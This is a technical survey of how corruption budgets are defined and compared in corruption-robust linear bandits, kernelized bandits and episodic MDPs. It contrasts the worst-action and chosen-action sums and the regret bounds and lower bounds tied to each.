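# How corruption is measured in linear bandits, kernelized bandits and Markov decision processes

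## Learning from tampered feedback: the three problems and the idea of a corruption budget

In a bandit problem, a learner picks one action each round and sees only that action's reward. In the corrupted version, an adversary alters some of the rewards before the learner sees them. Researchers judge algorithms for this setting by how fast performance declines as the tampering grows. To do this, they measure the amount of tampering with a number, usually written C and called the corruption level or corruption budget.

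A website choosing which news story to put on its front page faces a bandit problem. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats Yahoo's front page this way. When a visitor arrives, the site shows one article from a pool and receives a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected payoff is its click-through rate. The site never observes whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article. It therefore has to show some unpromising articles to learn about them, and each time it may lose a click that the current favourite would have earned.

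Clicks are also easy to fake. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a bot that runs searches to trigger a particular advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular and a competitor's takes its place. A small amount of fake feedback can do a lot of harm, because standard algorithms base most of their decisions on a few early observations. Active arm elimination, for example, tries all actions in turn and permanently drops those that look clearly worse than the current best. An adversary can make it drop the best action by corrupting on the order of log T early rounds out of T, and the learner then loses some reward in every later round.

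### Regret, and when a bound is empty

Regret is the total true reward of the best fixed action minus that of the learner's choices. If μ(a) is the expected true reward of action a, and a* is the best action, then

R_T = Σ_t (μ(a*) − μ(a_t)), summed over rounds t = 1, …, T.

Suppose the best article has a click rate of 5% and the site shows one with 3%. That round adds 0.02 to the regret, whether or not the visitor clicked. Without corruption, good algorithms keep regret near √T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

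A bound of √T + C means that each unit of corruption costs the learner at most about one unit of reward. Over a million rounds √T is 1,000, and an adversary with a budget of 1,000 at most doubles the guarantee. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no round can cost more than 1 and regret cannot exceed T. A guarantee above T is empty, or "vacuous", since a learner that chose the worst action every time would satisfy it too. With √T + C this happens only when C is close to T, and *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) accordingly restricts attention to C ≤ T. Bounds of other shapes give out much sooner, as the values for T = 1,000,000 show:

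| Shape of the bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| √T + √(CT) | 11,000 | about 32,600 | 101,000 |
| √T + C² | 11,000 | empty | empty |
| (1 + C)√T | 101,000 | empty | empty |

In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) raise this objection to earlier results with a C² term, which are meaningful only when C is below √T.

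No algorithm can avoid regret that grows linearly with C. Lykouris and his co-authors show this with two actions whose true rewards are 1 and 0. If the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess, and loses C/2 on average. The best possible regret bound in terms of T and C alone therefore has the form √T + C. In linear problems, regret also depends on the number of features, d. For one common way of measuring C, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives d√T + dC as the rate at which upper and lower bounds for stochastic linear bandits match, up to logarithmic factors.

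### The finite-arm definition

The budget idea comes from bandits with a finite number K of unrelated actions, called arms. In the 2018 model each round has four steps. The learner fixes a probability for each arm, and nature draws a true reward for every arm. The adversary looks at those rewards, at the learner's probabilities and at the past, and replaces the rewards with values of its own between 0 and 1. Only then does the learner draw an arm and see its altered reward. The adversary's total corruption is

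C = Σ_t max_a |altered reward of arm a in round t − true reward of arm a in round t|.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) uses the same sum. The maximum suits an adversary that must commit before it knows which arm the learner will draw, because it bounds the corruption on every arm the learner could draw. It also means that after n plays of an arm, corruption can have moved the arm's average reward by at most C/n. If C is known, the learner can add C/n to its usual margin of error of about √(log T / n), and with high probability it will never drop the best arm. An arm whose true mean is Δ below the best is then dropped after roughly (log T)/Δ² + C/Δ plays. Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes roughly (log T)/Δ + C in total.

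The maximum over arms is not essential even here. Lykouris and colleagues show that the regret from arm a depends only on the larger of a's total corruption and the best arm's, because they compare a only with the best arm in their proof. Their main attack corrupts only the best arm.

Both finite-arm papers measure corruption as the change from the reward drawn before tampering, so turning one visitor's non-click into a click counts as 1 even if the article's click rate is 5%. Wei and colleagues instead compare expected rewards with and without the tampering. The rest of this report uses their definition and writes c_t(a) for the corruption of action a in round t.

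The papers also define regret differently. Lykouris and his co-authors measure it on the altered rewards in their main theorem, while Gupta and colleagues use the true means. Switching from one definition to the other changes regret by at most 2C, which barely affects a bound that already contains a multiple of C, but the choice does affect which guarantees are possible. On altered rewards, an algorithm built for fully adversarial problems, such as Exp3, guarantees regret of about √T however large C is, because gains in the corrupted rounds can offset losses in the clean ones. The C/2 argument shows that no algorithm can guarantee this on true rewards. Gupta and his co-authors prefer to leave out the corrupted rewards because a site gains nothing from fake clicks. Below, regret means regret on true rewards unless stated otherwise.

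### Three problems with structure

A site with thousands of articles cannot try each of them often enough to learn its click rate separately. In a **linear bandit**, every action is a known vector of d features, and its expected reward is the inner product ⟨θ, a⟩ with an unknown parameter vector θ. A click on one football story then raises the estimate for all football stories. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, by Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), the learner observes

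y_t = ⟨θ, a_t⟩ + ε_t + c_t(a_t),

where ε_t is zero-mean noise. The corruption need not be linear in the features. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, let it be an arbitrary bounded function on the action set, so the adversary may discredit one article and leave a near-identical one alone. When the available actions change from round to round, as they do with new visitors and new stories, the problem is a linear contextual bandit.

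**Kernelized bandits** drop the linear form and ask only for smoothness. Actions are points x in a continuous domain, such as the settings of a robot's controller, and the expected reward is an unknown function f(x). A kernel k(x, x′) scores the similarity of two points. Weighted sums of the functions k(·, x′), together with their limits, make up a space called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which each function has a norm that is small if it varies gently and large if it is jagged. The learner assumes that the norm of f is at most some B. A linear kernel gives back the linear bandit. The role of dimension passes to the information gain,

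γ_T = max over x_1, …, x_T of ½ log det(I + K/λ),

where K is the matrix of similarities between the sampled points and λ is a noise parameter. For the widely used squared-exponential kernel on a d-dimensional domain, γ_T grows only like (log T)^(d+1). Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, point out that similarity cuts both ways: one sample informs the learner about a whole neighbourhood, and one corrupted sample can mislead it about the same neighbourhood.

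In an **episodic Markov decision process** (MDP) the learner makes a sequence of H decisions. Think of a site that plans a whole visit of H pages. At each step the learner observes a state s (what the reader has seen so far), takes an action a, collects a reward with mean r(s, a), and moves to a next state drawn from the transition kernel p(·|s, a). A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state and step, and its value is the expected total reward of an episode. Values follow from the last step backwards:

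Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) V_{h+1}(s′), with V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s, a) and V_{H+1} = 0.

Regret is the sum, over T episodes, of the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the learner used. When H = 1, no later step depends on the transition, so the problem is a bandit again, as *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes. Reward scales vary between papers. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so a regret bound is trivial only above HT. Wei and his co-authors divide rewards by H, which keeps the threshold at T.

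### Least squares, confidence sets and optimism

Most algorithms for these problems combine three ingredients, which *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) sets out for the linear case.

Regularised least squares estimates θ by the vector that best fits past rewards, with a penalty λ on its squared length:

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_{s<t} a_s y_s, where V_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} a_s a_sᵀ.

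The matrix V_t records how much the learner has explored in each direction of feature space.

A confidence set contains all parameters that remain plausible given the data. Here it is an ellipsoid around the estimate, (θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t) ≤ β_t, narrow in well-explored directions and wide in the others. With noise of scale σ, a bound S on the length of θ, and

√β_t = σ √(2 log(det(V_t)^½ / (δ det(λI)^½))) + √λ S,

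the ellipsoid contains the true θ in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The error in predicting the reward of an action a is then at most √β_t · ‖a‖, with the length of a taken in the metric V_t⁻¹. That length is large for actions unlike any the learner has tried.

The learner chooses optimistically: it searches all plausible parameters and all actions for the pair with the highest predicted reward, and plays that action. If the true θ is in the plausible set, the predicted reward is at least the true reward of the best action. The loss in the round is then no more than the difference between the predicted and true rewards of the action played, which is at most 2√β_t · ‖a_t‖. The learner therefore loses much only when it plays an action it knew little about, and it learns from playing that action. The squared lengths ‖a_t‖², each capped at 1, add up to at most order d log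 T over the whole run. Since β_T is also of order d log T, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a total regret of about d√T.

Algorithms for kernelized bandits and MDPs use the same scheme. In kernelized bandits, GP-UCB computes a posterior mean and standard deviation for f at every point and plays the point where the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is highest. In tabular MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions, UCBVI adds a bonus to each estimated Q-value that shrinks as visits to that state-action pair accumulate.

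Corruption adds the term V_t⁻¹ Σ_{s<t} a_s c_s(a_s) to the least-squares estimate. Noise tends to cancel in this sum, but an adversary can choose corruptions that do not. The true θ may then lie outside the ellipsoid, and the argument for optimism fails at its first step. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett illustrate this by running GP-UCB on a function with a global peak and a lower local peak. The adversary lowers observations near the global peak by a third of the peak's height until the total corruption reaches 3.5. GP-UCB stops sampling there early and keeps sampling around the lower peak, at a constant loss per round. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) states that this family of algorithms can fail when total corruption is of order log T, the same order that defeats arm elimination.

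### What the budget has to count

The usual fix is to widen the confidence set by an amount that depends on C, so the learner must know C or an upper bound on it. Liu and colleagues assume this, as does most earlier work on linear bandits, and the assumption holds below unless stated otherwise. But Wei and colleagues remark that such knowledge is rare in practice, and their method runs several algorithms side by side, each tuned to a different guess at C.

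When the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations are at most about as likely as under a normal distribution, the learner can also limit the harm an adversary does in any single round. Suppose expected true rewards lie in [0, 1]. Then, except with probability of order δ, an uncorrupted observation falls between −c log(1/δ) and 1 + c log(1/δ) for some constant c. Anything outside that range is almost certainly corrupted, and Wei and colleagues have the learner clip it to the nearest end of the range. A corruption of a million then does no more harm than one of order log(1/δ), so an adversary has to corrupt many rounds to do lasting damage. For clicks, the range is 0 to 1. Clipping is less useful when the noise has heavy tails, because uncorrupted observations can then be extreme too. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026)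 reports that most work on corrupted linear contextual bandits assumes sub-Gaussian noise.

When an adversary can alter only one number per round, the natural measure of corruption is the sum of the absolute changes. A bandit adversary can alter the reward of every action, which in a kernelized problem means infinitely many numbers per round, but the learner observes only one of them. The finite-arm papers count the largest change in each round, but one could equally count only the change to the action played, and several other measures are in use. In an MDP the adversary may also change where actions lead. A tampered transition kernel can give a different probability distribution over next states at every state and action, and there is no obvious way to compare a changed transition, such as sending a reader to the wrong page, with a changed reward, such as a fake click. Lykouris, Simchowitz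 and colleagues avoid the problem by counting corrupted episodes, so an episode adds 1 to their C whether the adversary slightly changed a single reward or replaced the entire process.

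## The two basic sums: corruption on the worst action and on the chosen action

With c_t(a) again the corruption of action a in round t, and a_t the action played, the two most common ways to add up corruption over a run are

C_∞ = Σ_t max_a |c_t(a)| and C = Σ_t |c_t(a_t)|.

The worst-action corruption, C_∞, sums the largest corruption on any action in each round. The finite-arm papers use this sum, and Li, Lou and Shan (2019) applied it to linear bandits in *Stochastic Linear Optimization with Adversarial Corruption*. Bogunovic and colleagues use the chosen-action corruption, C, which excludes corruption on actions the learner did not play.

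The action played is one of the available actions, so |c_t(a_t)| ≤ max_a |c_t(a)| in every round. Summing over rounds gives C ≤ C_∞. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) states this inequality to relate its results to earlier ones. The sums are equal only if the learner plays a most-corrupted action in every round. C_∞ has no similar upper bound in terms of C, because if the adversary corrupts only one action and the learner never plays it, C is 0 while C_∞ can be as large as T.

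A regret bound that grows with C therefore still holds when C_∞ replaces C, but a bound in C_∞ does not imply the same bound in C. Although C is the smaller number, researchers call it the strong measure and C_∞ the weak one, because the names describe the adversary associated with each sum.

### From the adversary to the measure

The finite-arm papers assume a weak adversary, which commits to its corruption before the learner draws an action. A strong adversary chooses its corruption after seeing the action. These terms vary between papers. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind "medium" and keeps "weak" for an adversary that also ignores the learner's past choices.

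Liu and colleagues show that one type of adversary is enough for both cases, provided the way of counting changes. Their argument rewrites a strong adversary as a planner:

1. In round t the strong adversary knows the history H_{t−1} and sees the action a_t. Its strategy is a rule g, and the corruption it applies is g(H_{t−1}, a_t).
2. The history is complete before the learner draws a_t. A planner can therefore apply the rule to every action in advance and write down the results: c_t(a) = g(H_{t−1}, a) for all a.
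3. The learner draws a_t, and the planner carries out the entry for that action. The corruption is c_t(a_t) = g(H_{t−1}, a_t), exactly as before. The learner receives the same feedback, so its later behaviour and its regret are the same too.
4. The strong adversary spent |g(H_{t−1}, a_t)| in this round. The planner's cost is the same if it pays only for the entry it carried out, and over the whole run this comes to Σ_t |c_t(a_t)| = C.

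The reverse also holds, because a strong adversary can imitate any planner by waiting for a_t and applying the corruption planned for that action. Suppose an attacker takes 0.5 off the reward whenever a site shows article 7. The equivalent plan lists −0.5 for article 7 and 0 for every other article in every round, but it adds 0.5 to the chosen-action sum only in rounds when the site shows article 7.

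A weak adversary must commit to a level of corruption before the action is drawn, so the level has to cover any action that might be drawn. The smallest level that covers a plan c_t(·) is max_a |c_t(a)|, which gives C_∞ when summed over rounds.

A regret bound in C therefore holds against a strong adversary, who can react to the current action, while a bound in C_∞ holds against a weak one, who cannot. The strong adversary is more dangerous for the same budget. With a budget of 100, it can carry out attacks that would require a far larger budget from the weak adversary.

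Bogunovic et al. and He et al. also let the adversary see the round's noise before it acts. The rewriting still works if the plan has an entry for each pair of action and noise value.

### Two plans with the same C

Suppose there are T = 10,000 rounds and ten arms, which are the standard unit vectors in d = 10 dimensions, so the reward of one arm gives no information about the others.

In Case A, the adversary plans a corruption of size 1 on arm 1 in each of the 10,000 rounds and does not corrupt the other nine arms. The learner plays arm 1 in 100 rounds. Then C_∞ = 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 and C = 100 × 1 = 100.

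**Case B.** The adversary plans a corruption of size 0.01 on every arm in every round. Each round adds 0.01 to both sums whatever the learner plays, so C_∞ = C = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

C is 100 in both cases, although the data are very different. In case A, the learner has 100 useless observations of arm 1 and 9,900 clean observations of the rest. In case B, every observation is slightly corrupted. C_∞ differs by a factor of 100 between the two cases.

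The value of C in case A also depends on something the adversary did not choose, namely how often the learner plays arm 1:

| Learner | Plays of arm 1 | C in case A | C_∞ in case A | Both sums in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never plays arm 1 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Plays arm 1 in 1% of rounds | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Plays all arms equally often | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Always plays arm 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

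More generally, if the learner draws action a with probability p_t(a), round t adds Σ_a p_t(a)|c_t(a)| to C on average. This amount depends on both the adversary's corruptions and the learner's probabilities. The amount added to C_∞ depends only on the corruptions, so an adversary can know it before the learner draws an action.

C_∞ can still depend on the learner, because an adversary that watches past play may plan differently against different algorithms. Gupta and colleagues point out that this makes their corruption level a random variable, and they state their regret bound in terms of its value in the actual run. Lykouris and colleagues instead require the total to stay below a fixed bound in every possible run. C_∞ is the same for every algorithm only when the adversary fixes its whole plan before round 1, and even then C can differ between algorithms.

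### Why the learner's random draws matter

The gap between the sums comes from the learner's randomness. Suppose a learner plays an arm in n rounds picked at random from a stretch of N, and a weak adversary has planned total corruption S on that arm over those N rounds. About Sn/N of this corruption falls in rounds when the learner plays the arm. The learner averages n observations, so the corruption shifts the average by about S/N. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues relies on this. They prove that with high probability the shift is at most 2S/N, plus a small term that fits within the usual margin of error. Li and colleagues use the same step in linear bandits, where they sample a set of basis vectors at random.

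A strong adversary can save its whole budget S for the n rounds in which the learner plays the arm. It then moves the average by S/n, which is N/n times as much.

In the ten-arm example, a learner that draws arms uniformly plays each about 1,000 times. If it is given the bound C_∞ ≤ 100, it can trust each arm's average reward to within about 0.02, plus noise. If it is given only C ≤ 100, it must allow for an error of 0.1, because all the corruption may have fallen on one arm. The true error in case B is 0.01.

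The same arithmetic appears in algorithms for adversarial rewards. Many of these divide each observed reward by the probability of drawing that action, to make up for the rounds in which they did not draw it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* explains that a strong adversary can exploit this by waiting until the learner draws a rarely sampled action and then corrupting its reward, so that the corruption enters the estimate with a large weight. If the learner in case A draws arm 1 with probability 0.01, each observation of that arm has weight 100, and the 100 corrupted observations shift the arm's estimated total reward by 100 × 100 = 10,000. This equals C_∞, although C is only 100. Against a weak adversary, the large weight does no extra harm on average, because a corruption planned for arm 1 takes effect in only 1% of rounds.

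All this requires the learner to randomise. Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, observe that an adversary who knows the past may be able to predict the learner's policy but, if the policy is randomised, may still not know the action. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary who knows the algorithm and the history can compute a_t. Liu and colleagues use this to make the two sums equal. At the start of each round, the adversary sets the corruption of every action except a_t to zero. The learner never sees those actions' rewards in that round, so its observations don't change, but now C_∞ = C. In case A, the adversary would corrupt arm 1 only in the 100 rounds when the learner plays it, and C_∞ would fall from 10,000 to 100.

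Optimistic algorithms that always play the action with the highest upper confidence bound are deterministic apart from how they break ties. For them, a guarantee in terms of C_∞ is as hard to achieve as one in terms of C.

This also qualifies Wang and colleagues' warning against reading C ≤ C_∞ as a sign that the two models differ only slightly. In their example, an attacker lowers the best arm's reward below the mean of the runner-up whenever the learner plays the best arm. The learner soon plays that arm only rarely, so C may grow as slowly as log T. They argue that an adversary who must commit before the learner acts has to corrupt the best arm in all T rounds to get the same effect. This is true if the adversary cannot predict the learner's draws, but against a deterministic learner the committed adversary can time its corruptions as well as the attacker in the example.

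### Comparing bounds between algorithms

Because C depends on the learner, two algorithms that face the same plan can have different values of C, and the one with the smaller C may have more regret. In case A, suppose arm 1 is the best arm, with a true mean of 1 that the adversary makes look like 0, and the other nine arms have mean 0.5. A learner that stops playing arm 1 after 100 plays loses 0.5 in each of the other 9,900 rounds, so it has C = 100 and a regret of 4,950. A learner that draws all arms uniformly has C of about 1,000 and a regret of about 4,500. The first learner has the smaller C because the attack made it stop playing the corrupted arm.

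It is therefore a mistake to rank two algorithms under the same attack by inserting each one's own C into its bound. A plot of regret against C has the same problem, because the same attack appears at a different horizontal position for each algorithm. C_∞ avoids this problem if the attack does not depend on past play.

Theorists usually assume a cap on C. Two bounds with the same cap are comparable as worst-case guarantees, since each holds for every adversary that keeps C within the cap against the algorithm in question. But which attacks stay within the cap depends on the algorithm. With a cap of C = 100, the adversary in case A can continue its attack for about 1,000 rounds against the uniform learner, and for all 10,000 rounds against a learner that tries arm 1 in 1% of rounds. With a cap of C_∞ = 100, it must stop after 100 rounds against any learner.

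Comparing a bound in C with a bound in C_∞ is harder still, because which one is smaller can depend on the attack. Suppose, with invented constants, that one algorithm guarantees regret of at most √T + 10C and another guarantees at most √T + C_∞. In case B the first bound is 1,100 and the second is 200. In case A, if the first algorithm plays arm 1 in 100 rounds, its bound is again 1,100, but the second bound is 10,100, which exceeds T. Someone who expects many small disturbances across all actions would prefer the second guarantee, and someone who expects heavy tampering with a few rarely played actions would prefer the first.

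### Which sum each paper uses

Most papers on linear bandits write their budget as C, whether they mean the worst-action sum or the chosen-action sum. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker see the arm before attacking, so their C is the chosen-action sum. *Achieving Near Instance-Optimality and Minimax-Optimality in Stochastic and Adversarial Linear Bandits Simultaneously* (2021) uses the worst-action sum, and only for corruptions that are linear in the action's features. More recently, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses C for the worst-action sum, while *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, from a few months later, uses C for the chosen-action sum.

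| Paper | Problem | Sum | Symbol in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | linear | worst action | C |
| *Achieving Near Instance-Optimality and Minimax-Optimality in Stochastic and Adversarial Linear Bandits Simultaneously* | linear, with linear corruption | worst action | C |
| Zhao and colleagues | linear contextual | worst action, rescaled | C |
| Wei and colleagues | linear, linear contextual, MDPs | worst action | C^a |
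| *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* | linear contextual | worst action | C |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | linear | chosen action | C |
| Ding and colleagues | linear contextual | chosen action | C |
| He and colleagues | linear contextual | chosen action | C, with C′ for the worst action |
| Liu and colleagues | linear | both | C and C_∞ |
| *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* | linear, with adversarial rewards | chosen action | C, with C_∞ for the worst action |

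Zhao and colleagues divide the sum by R + 1, where R bounds the size of the noise, so their corruption values can't be compared directly with unscaled sums. With R = 1, the corruption in case B would be 50 in their units.

The safest way to identify which sum a paper uses is to read the order of moves in its problem statement, since comparison tables sometimes merge the two. Wei and colleagues list the bound of Bogunovic and colleagues under the worst-action sum. This is correct, because C ≤ C_∞, but it omits that the bound also holds against an adversary who sees the action. He and colleagues make a more serious slip in the other direction. They note in their text that Zhao and colleagues use the worst-action sum, but their table states Zhao's bounds with a plain C, the symbol for the chosen-action sum. A reader who takes the table literally would conclude that these bounds hold against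 an adversary who sees the action, which Zhao's model does not include.

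## What each sum costs in linear bandits

For stochastic linear bandits with a fixed action set, the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, is d√T + √d·C_∞ in terms of worst-action corruption and d√T + d·C in terms of chosen-action corruption. The d√T term is the regret without corruption. Each unit of corruption adds about √d to the regret if the adversary commits before the learner draws an action, and about d if the adversary sees the action first. With 100 features, each unit adds about 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

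He et al. (2022) proved the upper bound in C, which matches a lower bound from Bogunovic et al. (2020). Because C ≤ C_∞, the 2022 result also guarantees d√T + d·C_∞, but the best lower bound at the time had only √d·C_∞. That bound came from work by Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) on rewards that are not quite linear. Liu et al. (2024) gave an algorithm that achieves √d·C_∞, matching the lower bound.

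### Where the factor √d comes from

Suppose the learner draws m actions independently from a fixed distribution p. Let G = Σ_a p(a) a aᵀ, and let the learner estimate θ by

θ̂ = (mG)⁻¹ Σ_t a_t y_t.

Without corruption this estimate is right on average. With corruption, the estimated reward of an action u moves by

(1/m) Σ_t w(a_t) c_t(a_t), where w(a) = uᵀG⁻¹a.

Here w(a) is the weight of an observation of action a in the estimate for u. We bound it using the length ‖a‖ = √(aᵀG⁻¹a). A G-optimal design is a distribution p that minimizes the length of the longest available action. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that every available action then has length at most √d.

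A weak adversary fixes c_t(·) before the draw, with |c_t(a)| ≤ ε_t for every a. On average over the draw, round t contributes at most

ε_t Σ_a p(a)|w(a)| ≤ ε_t √(Σ_a p(a) w(a)²) = ε_t √(uᵀG⁻¹GG⁻¹u) = ε_t ‖u‖ ≤ √d·ε_t.

The first inequality holds because an average of absolute values never exceeds the root mean square. A strong adversary sees a_t first, so there is nothing to average over. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

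|w(a_t)| |c_t(a_t)| ≤ ‖u‖ ‖a_t‖ |c_t(a_t)| ≤ d·|c_t(a_t)|.

A committed adversary faces the average weight, which is at most √d, while an adversary who waits can save its budget for the rounds with the largest weight, which may be d. Over m rounds, the estimate for u therefore moves by at most √d·C_∞/m in the first case and d·C/m in the second. The actual draws differ from their average, but by a concentration inequality, this adds only terms as small as the usual margin for noise.

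How close the average weight comes to √d depends on the action set. If the actions are the d unit vectors and p is uniform, then G = I/d, and w(a) is d for a = u and 0 for all other actions. The average weight is 1, so a committed adversary moves the estimate by at most ε_t. If the actions are instead all 2^d vectors with coordinates ±1/√d, p is again uniform, and u is the vector whose coordinates are all positive, then w(a) is a sum of d random signs, and its average size is about 0.8√d. The adversary can plan +ε_t on actions with positive weight and −ε_t on those with negative weight, which moves the estimate for u by about 0.8√d·ε_t.

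For unrelated arms, then, the corruption terms for the two adversaries differ by a factor of d, not just √d. This agrees with the rates Liu and colleagues list for K-armed bandits with adversarial rewards, √(KT) + C_∞ and √(KT) + K·C.

### Which bound is smaller

The bound in C_∞ is the smaller one when √d·C_∞ < d·C, that is, when C_∞/C is below √d. In the ten-arm example with T = 10,000, √d is about 3.2 and the uncorrupted term d√T is 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the corruption terms are:

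| | C_∞ | C | √d·C_∞ | d·C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (size 1 on arm 1, which the learner plays in 1% of rounds) | 10,000 | 100 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| Case B (size 0.01 on every arm) | 100 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |

In case B, the ratio C_∞/C is 1, and the bound in C_∞ is about a third of the bound in C. In case A, the ratio is 100, and only the bound in C is informative because the bound in C_∞ exceeds T. The bound in C_∞ compares better when there are more features. With d = 100, it is the smaller of the two until C_∞ reaches ten times C.

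The algorithm of Liu and colleagues takes either √d·C_∞ or d·C as an input, so someone has to choose between these budgets beforehand and cannot take the smaller one afterward.

### Why d·C is unavoidable

Bogunovic and colleagues prove that for every dimension d there is a problem with d actions in which any algorithm, even one that knows C, has regret of order dC with probability at least ½.

Let the actions be the d unit vectors. One of them, picked at random, has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the adversary lowers its reward to 0, which uses one unit of its budget C. All arms look the same until the learner has played the good arm more than C times. In the first dC/2 rounds, fewer than half of the arms can receive more than C plays. With probability at least ½, the good arm is therefore still hidden after these rounds, and the learner has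 lost 1 in all but at most C of them. In that case its regret is at least dC/2 − C, which is 400 for ten arms and a budget of 100.

A weak adversary can run the same attack on a learner whose draws it cannot predict, but it must plan to corrupt the good arm in each of the dC/2 rounds. C_∞ is therefore dC/2, and the regret is only about one unit per unit of C_∞. The regret per unit of C is much higher because corruption adds to C only when the learner pulls the good arm, which is rare with d arms.

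### Randomized phased elimination

The algorithm that reaches both rates works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. The first has d log(|𝒜|T/δ) rounds, where |𝒜| is the number of actions and δ the permitted probability of failure. In an epoch of m rounds the learner

1. computes a G-optimal design over the actions it has not yet dropped;
2. draws an action from this design independently in every round;
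3. estimates θ from the data of this epoch alone, with the formula for θ̂ above;
4. drops every action whose estimated reward is below the best estimate by more than 8√(d log(|𝒜|T/δ)/m) + 2Z/m, where Z is √d·C_∞ or d·C.

With high probability, each estimated reward is off by at most half this threshold. The best action's estimate is then within the threshold of the highest estimate, so the learner keeps it. An action that survives an epoch of length m has a true gap of order √(d log(|𝒜|T/δ)/m) + Z/m. The next epoch has 2m rounds, so corruption adds about 2m · Z/m = 2Z to its regret, regardless of m. Over about log T epochs, corruption adds regret of order Z log T.

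The noise terms grow geometrically from epoch to epoch and sum to about √(dT log(|𝒜|T/δ)). If the action set is very large or infinite, the learner replaces it with a grid of at most T^d points, and the sum becomes d√T.

Bogunovic and colleagues used a similar scheme in 2020 and obtained d^{3/2}·C. Their learner plays each action in the design a set number of times and averages each action's rewards. It plays each action at least m/d times, up to constants and a very slowly growing factor, because an adversary could ruin an average taken over only a few plays. An adversary who puts all the corruption on one action can still move that action's average by about dC/m, and their way of combining the averages into an estimate of θ multiplies the bound by √d.

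Whether the learner plays each action a set number of times or draws actions independently matters even more for C_∞. A learner that plays set numbers of times in a fixed order is deterministic, so an adversary who knows the algorithm can make C_∞ equal to C. In the attack on d unit vectors, the adversary would corrupt the good arm only in the rounds when the learner plays it. The lower bound of order dC then becomes one of order d·C_∞.

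Liu and colleagues state in a proposition that every deterministic algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order d√T + d·C_∞. They point out that many earlier algorithms, including those of Bogunovic and colleagues and He and colleagues, therefore cannot achieve the √d·C_∞ rate, even with a better analysis. In case B, a deterministic learner needs an allowance of about 1,000 for corruption, while a randomised one needs 316.

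### Rewards that are themselves adversarial

In an adversarial linear bandit, an opponent picks the parameter vector θ_t each round after seeing the history, and the learner competes with the best fixed action on the true rewards ⟨θ_t, a⟩. Corruption adds a further difficulty because, unlike changes in θ_t, it need not be linear in the action's features, and regret still counts only the true rewards.

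A fixed design no longer works, because the learner has to shift probability towards actions that have done well. Most algorithms do this with follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), which in each round chooses the distribution that maximises estimated past reward minus a penalty that keeps the distribution from changing too fast. As the learner abandons an action u, its length ‖u‖ in the metric of the current distribution grows far beyond √d. A committed adversary can then bias the estimate for u by up to ε_t‖u‖.

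Liu and colleagues offset this bias with an exploration bonus, which makes neglected actions look better. They maintain an ellipsoid that grows just enough in each round to contain the ellipsoid of the current distribution, so the length L of u measured by the final ellipsoid is at least its length in any single round. The total bias on u is then at most C_∞·L. The bonus lowers the regret against u by αL² but also adds about αd to it, where α sets the bonus's strength. The bias that remains after this reduction, C_∞·L − αL², is at most C_∞²/(4α), so setting α = C_∞/√d makes both this term and αd of order √d·C_∞. The resulting regret is d√T + √d·C_∞, the same rate as for stochastic rewards.

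A strong adversary is harder to handle because it can wait until the learner draws a rarely played action and then corrupt that action's reward, which has a large weight in the estimates. If action j is drawn with probability p_j, the weight of its reward in j's own estimate is at most 1/p_j, with equality when j is orthogonal to all other actions.

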